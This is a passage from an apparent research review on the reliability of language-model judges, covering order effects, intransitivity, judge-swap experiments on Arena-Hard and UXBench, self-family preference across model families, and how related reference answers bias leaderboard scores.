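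They also counted how many of the judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, the average was 4.08. An average of 3.75 pairs per question got contradictory verdicts when the two answers were swapped, and each of those pairs requires at least one change. That leaves only 0.33 changes per question for contradictions between pairs, so most of what the measure counts as intransitivity is sensitivity to answer order.

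More reasoning improved consistency in this study. This is compatible with the GPT-4 Turbo result if the measures are considered separately, because GPT-4 Turbo's explanations also reduced its order effects and raised only the transitivity violations across three models. Feng and colleagues had more success with criteria than Xu and colleagues did. Order effects fell by 16% when a judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to all pairs.

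Strict cycles are rare in the newer tests as well. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compare the coherence of eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random verdicts. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. On the worst one, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples were cycles, close to the maximum of 20 possible with eight items. Removing all cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not consistently bring the rankings closer to those of humans.

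The six small judges in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, including GPT-5.4 mini, produced strict cycles in 0.0% of triples in both collections of texts. Between 4% and 29% of triples contained another kind of violation, in which the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred one of A and C. That is reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice but add up to a noticeable one. The rate of intransitivity was strongly correlated with the rate of order effects (0.93).

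*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that such lapses do little damage to a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the results by the gap in strength between the two items, so a reversal between near-equals hardly affects the fit. In one collection, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict in 78% of pairs when the answers were swapped, yet its ranking agreed with the human one about as well as GPT-5.4 nano's did. The argument holds when the items differ widely in strength. In most studies of alignment methods, the items are all close and the aim is to put near-equals in order, and the paper accepts that close pairs matter more in that case.

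The reported rate depends heavily on how a leaderboard handles ties. The usual rule records a tie when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and takes the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning and a 25% chance of losing in one order, and 40% and 50% in the other. The usual rule records a tie, while *TrustJudge* records a win for A because the total is 1.10 for a win and 0.75 for a loss. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, this method reduced the share of small sets of answers with a violation from 15.2% to 4.4%.

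The reported rate of intransitivity depends just as much on how it is measured. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% for Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval's prompts, but this is the share of answers that belong to a loop of preferences and ties of any length. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that it calls the best and the worst a tie, all seven belong to a loop and the measure gives 100%. Yet only 5 of the 35 triples violate transitivity, and none is a strict cycle.

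Yu and colleagues also trained small judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, with and without the roughly 20% that caused such loops. Removing those verdicts lowered the judges' average rate of loops from 64% to 51%, but raised their agreement with human verdicts only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

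## Changing the judge on Arena-Hard and UXBench

A judge can be consistent with itself and still rank models differently from another judge. Researchers measure this difference by keeping the prompts and answers the same and changing only the judge. Arena-Hard's developers did this when they launched the leaderboard in 2024, and two studies from 2026 go further.

### Arena-Hard's references and judges

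*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Arena-Hard. The reference is the March 2023 GPT-4, and the judge is GPT-4 Preview (11/06), which also judges AlpacaEval 2. Both are OpenAI models, but unlike on AlpacaEval 2, the reference answers are not the judge's own. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the model's answer with the reference in both orders on a five-level scale. A clear win counts as three narrow ones. Arena-Hard fits Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts and converts them into win rates against the reference. Since every comparison involves the reference, the fit ranks models in the same order as the weighted win rates would.

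Version 2.0 followed in spring 2025, according to the commit history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*. Its reference answers to 500 difficult prompts come from OpenAI's o3-mini. Yorke (2026) notes in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that the project's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, while the code defaults to GPT-4.1. Two papers that report Arena-Hard 2.0 scores may therefore have used judges from different developers.

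### Claude 3 Opus in place of GPT-4 Turbo

When LMSYS launched Arena-Hard, it published scores for nine models under two judges. The last column gives the average length of each model's answers.

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | Change | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0 | 76.3 | −1.7 | 619 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 | +11.4 | 541 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 | +16.8 | 552 |
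| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 56.1 | +14.6 | 505 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9 | 30.6 | −7.3 | 354 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8 | 34.7 | +9.9 | 401 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.4 | 34.8 | +11.4 | 457 |
| Yi 34B | 23.1 | 46.6 | +23.5 | 611 |
| Starling 7B | 23.0 | 45.0 | +22.0 | 530 |

(The post labels the Mixtral row 8x22B, but the score is the one its full leaderboard gives for 8x7B.)

The top four models keep their order, while the June 2023 GPT-4 falls from fifth to last. Nine of the 36 model pairs change order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.5. Some of those nine pairs were nearly tied with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

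When Opus is the judge, all three Claude models gain, by an average of 14 points, and the three open models gain an average of 19. LMSYS calls the Claude gains potential self-bias, but a preference for Claude cannot explain why the open models gain more.

Length may be part of the explanation. The June 2023 GPT-4 wrote the shortest answers, and Yi 34B wrote the second longest. LMSYS also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for more detailed answers, which raised its score by 13 points with Opus as judge and by 7 with GPT-4 Turbo.

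Opus also rarely rated an answer "significantly better", which could change the scores even if both judges always picked the same winner. Suppose a model wins 30 prompts narrowly, loses 30 narrowly and loses 40 clearly. If clear losses count three times, its score is 30 / (30 + 30 + 120), or 17%. If a milder judge rates all the losses as narrow, the score is 30%.

Li and colleagues later compared the rankings from four judges, and from one pair of judges, with Arena's human ranking of 20 models. Confident agreement is based on the pairs of models that Arena separates clearly. Each pair of models scores 1 if Arena-Hard confidently gives the same order, −1 if it confidently gives the opposite order, and 0 otherwise.

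| Judge | Confident agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 0.952 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 0.770 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 0.705 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 91.5% | 0.965 |

The combined judge did best on both measures. Li and colleagues also report that it reduced self-bias, but the evidence is thin. With GPT-4 Turbo alone, five OpenAI models ranked 0.6 places higher on average than in the human ranking, and four Claude models ranked 1.0 place lower. (The paper prints 0.8 for Claude, apparently because it divided by five.) With the combined judge, the OpenAI models ranked 0.4 places lower on average than in the human ranking and the Claude models 0.5 higher, mostly because Claude 2.1 rose three places.

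### Which qualities judges reward

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined which qualities of a response are related to these verdicts. Most of the models they tested were copies of Llama 3 8B with different post-training, the kind of models that alignment studies compare. They rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated five qualities separately and also gave an overall verdict. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

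The figure for style is less striking than it looks because the judge gave all its ratings together. It may have rated an answer's style highly just because it liked the answer overall.

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the top model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the score by 96% and extreme brevity by 63%, while a wrong fact in each answer cut it by only 13%. This is better evidence that the judge penalized errors lightly, although sarcasm affected the whole answer and the error only one statement.

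The earlier study also found that the reference and the judge's instructions affected scores more than the other choices it varied. This is consistent with the finding on Arena-Hard that the reference and the judge both matter.

Style control, part of version 2.0's official set-up, is a partial remedy because it cannot correct for factual errors that the judge misses. It adds terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Li and colleagues tested it by telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in as much detail as possible. This instruction raised the model's score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with it.

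### What a stable score can hide

Yorke tested how far Arena-Hard's verdicts depend on the judge and its instructions. The study uses version 2.0's 500 difficult prompts and stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the reference, o3-mini, a pair whose published result is close to 50%. GPT-4.1 judged them under eight sets of instructions, which combined three choices:

- Arena-Hard's usual criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first.
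- Reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict alone.
- No description of the task, or a note that it was a coding task.

Yorke ran the default instructions three times and the other seven sets of instructions twice. All runs took place on one day in October 2026 at temperature zero, which should minimize random variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had each judged the same answers once in May, under the default instructions. Each outcome is a win, tie or loss after averaging over both answer orders.

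| Change from the default | Change in score (points) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a rerun | 0.5 to 1.2 | 21.2% |
| Coding note | +0.5 | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict alone | −4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | within 0.2 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | −4.0 | 35.0% |

With Gemini as the judge, the overall score is almost the same as with GPT-4.1, yet more than a third of the outcomes differ. An unchanged rerun would produce about half as many differences. The rest are real disagreements between the judges that cancel out in the overall score. Changes between reruns cancel out in the same way. From the first default run to the second, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most changes were into or out of a tie, but Gemini picked the opposite winner on 7.9% of prompts and Claude on 8.5%, compared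 with 2.0% for a rerun.

Repeatable verdicts are not necessarily better. Under the verdict-alone instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. These instructions removed both the explanation and the step in which the judge writes its own answer, so the missing explanation may not be the cause.

Even small changes in score can affect ranks. Yorke combined each default run with Arena-Hard's published verdicts on 27 other models, and GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three runs. Several models were within about two points of it. The study does not show how much changing the judge would affect ranks, because Claude and Gemini judged only this one model against the reference. If Claude lowered every model's score by four points, the order would stay the same.

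The four-point drop with Claude as judge could mean that GPT-4.1 favours GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from the same developer. But Gemini, which like Claude comes from another developer, gave GPT-4.1 mini almost the same score as GPT-4.1 did. The May runs also used different settings for each judge, including a lower output limit for Claude, which may have affected the scores.

Verdicts changed most often on close calls. A rerun changed 43% of ties but only about 5% of the verdicts with the clearest winners. Close calls are probably common in studies of alignment methods, so single verdicts in those studies are likely to be even less repeatable than average. This matters most when researchers use the verdicts as training data, because random changes largely average out in a ranking, though a judge's consistent biases do not.

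The results only partly support Feuer and colleagues. On one programming prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples in the prompt and o3-mini's passed them, yet the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a clear win in May. The working program won under the accuracy-first instructions and with both other judges, but it also won with the default judge when Yorke repeated the run in August. Differences in length and formatting did not significantly predict which outcomes changed in the May runs, but Yorke does not rule out style as a cause.

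### UXBench: judges and their own families

Changing the judge had a much larger effect on *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. In one task, models write new replies for 4,900 conversations in which the user reacted badly to the original reply. The usual judge is a reward model, a grader that the team trained on about 17,000 replies with real user feedback. The team also tried general-purpose models as judges.

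When GPT-5.2 marked single replies as good or bad, it gave the three highest scores to itself, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the same way, ranked itself first and GPT-5.2 eleventh of 18. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is only 0.18. It is 0.51 for the ten models from neither judge's family, so much of the disagreement is about models from the judges' own families.

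Hong and colleagues then had three judges compare pairs of replies to 500 of the test cases. In the table, the first model in each match belongs to the judge's family. Its wins exclude ties, which made up at most 5.6% of verdicts. The last column gives the share of each model's replies that the reward model marked as good.

| Judge | Match | Wins for the first model | Reward model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
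| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 v Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 37.1% v 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 v DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.6% | 37.1% v 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 v Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 37.1% v 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 v Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 41.2% v 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 v Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 41.2% v 44.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro v GPT-5.1 | 83.8% | 57.1% v 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro v Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 57.1% v 44.5% |
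| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro v DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.4% | 57.1% v 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro v GPT-5.1 | 50.6% | 50.8% v 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro v Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 50.8% v 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 v GPT-5.1 | 41.2% | 44.5% v 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 v DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.6% | 44.5% v 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 v Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.4% | 44.5% v 57.1% |
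| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 v GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 36.0% v 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 v Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6% | 36.0% v 57.1% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that judges strongly prefer their own families, except for Claude Opus 4.7, which under-rates Claude models. The reward model's scores suggest that the results are more mixed. GPT-5.2's verdicts contradict those scores in all five of its matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts in its own favor agree with the scores, and it gives the older Gemini 2.5 Pro no visible advantage. Claude Opus 4.7 has lower reward-model scores than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its losses to them could be deserved. Its loss to GPT-5.1 is better evidence of under-rating, though Claude Opus 4.7 still gave itself 41.2% of that match, far more than the 16.6% GPT-5.2 gave it.

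The reward model is not neutral either, since it is built on Tencent's Hunyuan 3 and several of the researchers work at Tencent. Among the 17 models scored by all three judges, the reward model ranks Hunyuan 3 Preview 9th, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks it 14th and GPT-5.2 ranks it 16th. The reward model predicted users' reactions correctly 77.2% of the time, only slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (75.3%) and GPT-5.2 (75.0%).

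### Why a raw win rate cannot separate bias from quality

A judge's verdicts on two models reflect both the difference in their quality and any bias the judge has toward one of them. These two effects are additive on the log-odds scale, and a win rate gives only their sum. With ties counted as half, GPT-5.1's win rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro is 80.7% (log-odds 1.43) when GPT-5.2 is the judge and 14.7% (log-odds −1.76) when Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge.

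The two judges thus differ by 3.19, but this does not show which one is biased. If the models are equally good, both judges favour their own outputs by similar amounts. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is as much better as its verdicts imply, it is not biased towards itself, and GPT-5.2's bias accounts for the whole gap. The figures fit equally well with GPT-5.2 being unbiased and Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias accounting for the whole gap.

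Claude Opus 4.7, a judge from neither family, compared the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 with its own. Any bias for or against its own answers cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its verdicts imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat GPT-5.1 on about 68% of prompts. Its comparisons of the two models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 imply 67%. By that standard, the GPT and Gemini judges both favour their own family, and GPT-5.2 does so by about twice as much. But this relies on a single outside judge, which may prefer the way Gemini writes. Separating family preference from quality requires several outside judges or human verdicts on the same answers.

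## Four judge families scoring four model families

UXBench had only one outside judge, so its results could not show how much of a judge's support for its own family was bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had one judge from each of four model families compare answers from all four. Each answer therefore has one judge from its own family and three from other families, so the extra support from its own family's judge can be measured without knowing how good the answer is.

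The families are Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5, all with downloadable weights. The main run used the larger judge from each family, with 27 to 72 billion parameters. The 194 prompts come from MT-bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench. Four families form six pairs, and each judge scored every pair in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts.

For each pair of answers, the team averaged a judge's verdicts over the two orders. An answer scores 1 if it wins both times, 0 if it loses both times, and 0.5 if the judge reverses its verdict. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers. The two answers in each comparison split one point, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 50%.

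### Two ways to read the same verdicts

The natural test for bias is whether a judge, such as the Qwen judge, supports its own family's answers more than it supports the other families' answers. The alternative is whether it supports its own family's answers more than the other judges do. The last two columns give both gaps in percentage points, and the strength column gives Bradley-Terry scores based on the whole panel's verdicts.

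| Family | Strength | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Gap within its own judge | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.190 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | +0.052 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | −0.060 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | −0.182 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The gap between the score a judge gives its own family and the scores it gives the others has a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of that family's answers. Qwen wrote the strongest answers, which the other three judges also preferred, and Yi wrote the weakest. Looking only at this gap makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look perfectly fair.

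A correlation over four families is weak evidence by itself, but arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. Each judge's support averages 50% across the four families, so its within-judge gap is always four thirds of the amount by which its support for its own family exceeds 50%. For Qwen, that is 12.0 × 4/3 = 16.0 points. The gap therefore depends only on the judge's support for its own family, which reflects both bias and that family's quality. The four judges together gave Qwen 56.3%, so a Qwen judge that gave exactly that much, with no extra support for its own family, would still show a gap of 8.4 points. For Yi, the same calculation gives −8.0 points, which cancels almost all of the Yi judge's real preference for its own family.

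Comparing judges on the same answers removes this problem, because the quality of the answers doesn't depend on who judges them. All four families then get more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The average gain is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The correlation with strength falls to −0.24. Llama's gain is the least certain, with an interval of 0.7 to 6.0.

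The 6.7 points are slightly more than a judge adds in a single comparison. On average, the four judges gave their own families 55.1%, where judges with no family preference would have given 50%. The other 1.7 points arise because each judge, by favouring its own family, lowers the scores of the other three. An answer from the judge's own family therefore beats an equally good answer from another family about 55% of the time.

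Five points is a lot on a crowded leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues found that the median gap between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.1 points in May 2026.

### What the human check can and cannot rule out

The judges disagree along family lines, but comparing them doesn't show which is right. The Qwen judge might detect real merits in Qwen's answers that the other judges miss. For an outside measure of quality, the team had three annotators label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. It dropped one annotator under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs.

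All four judges gave usable verdicts on 248 of those pairs. Awuni and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the log-odds that a judge supports an answer rise when the judge and the model that wrote the answer belong to the same family. The estimate was 0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them. They conclude that including an external measure of quality does not weaken the effect.

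However, the design makes that result almost inevitable. Suppose the annotators preferred a Qwen answer to a Yi answer. Their verdict favours the answer from the judge's own family when Qwen is the judge, and counts against the answer from the judge's own family by the same amount when Yi is the judge. Across the whole panel, the human verdicts are therefore uncorrelated with family, whatever the annotators thought, so including them cannot account for the family effect. The same applies to the paper's controls for strength and answer length. A more informative test would check whether a judge's extra support goes to answers that people preferred or to answers they rejected.

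The direction of the effect is well supported for these four families. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 variations of the analysis, with different prompts, judge sizes and rules for ties, and the average lift was positive in all of them, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Much of the effect comes from the Qwen judge, since leaving it out lowers the lift to 3.7 points.

The team also repeated the experiment with smaller judges at full numerical precision and got a lift of 6.6 points, almost the same as in the main run with compressed models. The close match is partly luck, because the judges also differed in size, and compressed versions of the small judges had a lift of only 4.6 points. According to the paper, no judge scored its own answers. But the larger and smaller judges scored the same answers, so unless other models wrote them, one of the runs must include some preference for a judge's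 own answers, which is a separate effect.

### Text the judge finds predictable

Judges may favour answers from their own model family because the text is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured this familiarity using the probability each judge assigned to each token in the first 400 characters of an answer. The typical probability per token was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family and 25% for the others. When they added this measure to the regression, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. A broad measure of similarity in style and content did not predict a judge's support.

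This does not show that predictability causes the preference, as the paper acknowledges. Two models trained in similar ways may predict each other's wording and also score answers by similar standards. Rewording answers to make them less predictable without changing their quality would help separate the two explanations.

### Order reversals and panel composition

The judges were very sensitive to the order of the answers. The answer shown first won 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The share of pairs that changed winner was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

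Random mistakes alone cannot explain a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge has a real preference between two answers and picks the preferred one with probability p each time. It names different winners in the two orders with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is at most one half. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses its verdict with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

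With q at 0.88, this gives Gemma's 79%. Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so their reversals could come from either cause.

Scoring a pair as a tie when its verdict reverses with the order of the outputs cancels the position bias, but it also erases any family preference in that pair. Among pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the average lift is 21.1 points. Those pairs are a selected group in which the Qwen judge is overrepresented, so this figure isn't a better estimate of the true effect. It does suggest that a judge with less position bias could show a larger family preference under the same scoring rule.

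Awuni and colleagues also measured how often the winner on a prompt changes with the choice of judges, using the joint verdict of all four judges as the standard. When a panel included a judge related to one of the two models, 18.5% of outcomes differed from that standard. A Qwen judge alone differed on 22.1% of outcomes, and a Gemma judge alone on 58.3%. Dropping one family from the full panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

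Family preference explains only part of the 18.5%, because any change of judges alters some verdicts. The paper gives no comparable figure for panels without a related judge. Gemma's high rate mostly reflects its position bias, which leaves it with few clear winners. The outcomes are also for single prompts, and many such changes cancel out in a ranking, as they did when Yorke changed the judge on Arena-Hard.

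### GPT and Claude judges

No commercial model took part in that experiment. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested judges from the GPT and Claude families along with Llama 3 and Mistral. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored everyone's answers on up to six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people scored each answer too. The team's regression has roughly this form:

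judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus.

The coefficient β measures how closely a judge's scores follow the human scores. The family bonus is how much higher a judge scores an answer from its own model family than an answer from another family that people scored equally. The bonus was positive for GPT and Claude judges but not for Llama and Mistral judges. The GPT and Claude bonuses remained when the team controlled for length, replaced the human scores with scores from other models, or left out the two weakest models.

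This method compares answers scored by the same judge, so it relies on the human scores to remove differences in quality. The human raters' agreement was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Noisy scores remove only part of a quality difference, and the rest can look like bias. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were the two weakest models, so leftover quality differences could have lowered the estimates for their families, the two that showed no bonus. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings could inflate their estimates.

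The two studies overlap only on Llama, which had the smallest lift in one and no bonus in the other. These results agree weakly at best, because the studies used different model versions and scoring methods.

Newer judges from the same developer can have opposite biases. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 Arena battles in which a person had already chosen a winner. The table shows, in points, how much more each judge favored each developer's models than the human voters did.

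| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Each column compares judges on the same answers, as in the four-family experiment. Google's models got their highest support from Google's judge. Of all the judges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was the least supportive of OpenAI's models and the most supportive of Anthropic's. Luna ran with reasoning turned off and barely agreed with the voters, so its results may be a poor guide to OpenAI's other judges. Opus and Sonnet supported Claude models more than the voters did, and Haiku supported them less.

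Han and Kim's measure takes a judge's figure for its own developer and subtracts the average for the other four developers, which include Mistral and Alibaba. Opus scores +17.3 points. But it favoured Google's models almost as much as it favoured Claude models, and much of its score comes from its low support for Mistral and Alibaba. All five judges supported those two developers' models less than voters did.

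Arena's analysis of twelve judges, which Han and Kim summarise, found that most favour answers from sibling models. Smaller checks found weak or mixed effects:

- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge gave Qwen's feedback a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.
- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On one, Gemini led GPT-5.4 by 0.12 with GPT-5.4 as judge and by 0.09 with Gemini as judge, the opposite of family preference. On the other, the leads were 0.12 and 0.23.
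- *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared two judges that labelled personality traits in answers. Replacing a Gemini judge with a Claude one lowered the Gemini models' average trait scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to GPT models.

### What happens when the reference is related to the judge

Leaderboards often use a reference from the judge's own family. On AlpacaEval, the reference and the judge are the same model. *JudgeArena* (2026), a package that reproduces several benchmarks, lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as Arena-Hard 2.0's reference for creative writing prompts, in addition to o3-mini. Each of Arena-Hard 2.0's two possible judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, is therefore related to one of its references.

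A simple model shows what such a relation would do. Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus d, in log-odds, to every answer from a related model. For a ranked model with strength s and a reference with strength r,

log-odds(model beats reference) = (s + d·f) − (r + d·g),

where f is 1 if the ranked model is related to the judge and 0 if it isn't, and g is the same for the reference. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add the same kind of term to the Bradley-Terry model.

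A value of 0.2 for d is realistic, since the 55.1% that judges gave their own families in the four-family experiment corresponds to log-odds of 0.20. On the Elo scale, it is about 35 points. If the ranked models and the reference are all equally good, the expected win rates are:

| Reference | Unrelated model | Related model |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the judge | 45% | 50% |
| Unrelated to the judge | 50% | 55% |

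As with AlpacaEval's judge, the reference's constant bonus, d·g, does not affect the ranking, but the ranked models' own bonuses do. The related model leads by five points with either reference, although the two models are equally good. If the unrelated model were better by 0.1, it would still lose, scoring 47.5% against the related model's 50% with the related reference, and 52.5% against 55% with the unrelated one. Using an unrelated judge would remove the related model's bonus, but replacing the reference would not.

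A related reference does affect claims about the reference. AlpacaEval lists its reference at 50%, and papers often report that a new model has passed that mark. With d at 0.2, an unrelated model has to be 35 Elo points better than the reference to reach 50%.

A round robin doesn't remove the bonus either. Each model related to the judge beats each unrelated one slightly too often, so fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results gives s + d·f instead of s. These scores fit the biased verdicts perfectly, so a check for intransitive judgements wouldn't detect the bias. Katoch and colleagues point out that more comparisons make the result more precise but don't remove the bias.

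Katoch and colleagues estimate a same-family bonus of 0.411 for GPT-4 on MT-bench, which would give a related model a 60% win rate against an equally good unrelated one. That estimate deserves little weight because it has no confidence interval and because their correction raises the scores of models affiliated with the judge's provider, whereas removing a bias in those models' favour should lower them.

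Alignment studies compare copies of one base model, which all have the same relation to the judge, so under this model of the bonus, the bonus does not affect their ranking. An important exception is a method that trains on the judge's outputs, which can bring one copy closer to the judge than the others.

A panel with one judge from each family would also even out the bonuses, as long as every ranked model belongs to one of those families. A model from any other family would still be at a disadvantage.

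### When the simple model fails

In the model, one bonus applies equally to every prompt. In practice, some verdicts are too clear for a small bonus to change, so a related reference can still reorder models. Suppose model A has a 51% chance of winning on every prompt, while model B is certain to win on half the prompts and certain to lose on the other half. A leads by 51% to 50%. If the judge adds 0.2 to the reference, A drops to 46% and B stays at 50%, so B leads. Real models differ less sharply, but they do have different strengths on different prompts.

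Saturation also shrinks the ranked models' bonuses when the reference is very strong. If an unrelated model wins 5% of its comparisons, an equally good related model wins only 6%.

The model also fails if the bonus depends on the pair. A judge sees both answers at once, so a familiar style may help the reference more when the other answer is written very differently. Suppose the reference gains 0.3 against one unrelated model and 0.1 against another of the same quality. Their win rates would be 43% and 47.5%, while an unrelated reference would put both at 50%, so choosing a related reference would change the order. If the bonus only varied from one ranked model to another, the reference's share would stay constant and the claim about references would still hold.

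The UXBench results allow a rough test of whether bonuses are additive, because each judge there compared the same two rivals with two models from its own family. If bonuses are additive, both models should imply the same gap between the rivals. Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts implied nearly the same result with either Claude model as the reference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, Claude Opus 4.7 would beat GPT-5.1 on about 54% of prompts with either Gemini model as the reference. GPT-5.2's verdicts are less consistent, implying that Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat Claude Opus 4.7 on about 54% of prompts when GPT-5.1 is the reference, but only 45% when GPT-5.5 is. With 500 test cases per match, that difference is about 1.6 times its sampling error, so it could be chance.

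## Testing whether judges favour their own answers

AlpacaEval's judge compares every model's answers with stored answers that the judge itself wrote, so any preference for its own writing affects every score. Awuni and colleagues could not measure that preference in their four-family experiment because they studied only whether judges favour a model family. Studies of whether judges favour their own answers report different strengths for the effect, largely because they define it differently.

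### Recognising and preferring one's own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person, and asked it to pick the better summary in one test and its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

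Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised the models' accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it. Copies trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers took this as evidence that side effects of training do not explain the link. But any training could also change both scores together, for example by making the model more confident in all its choices.

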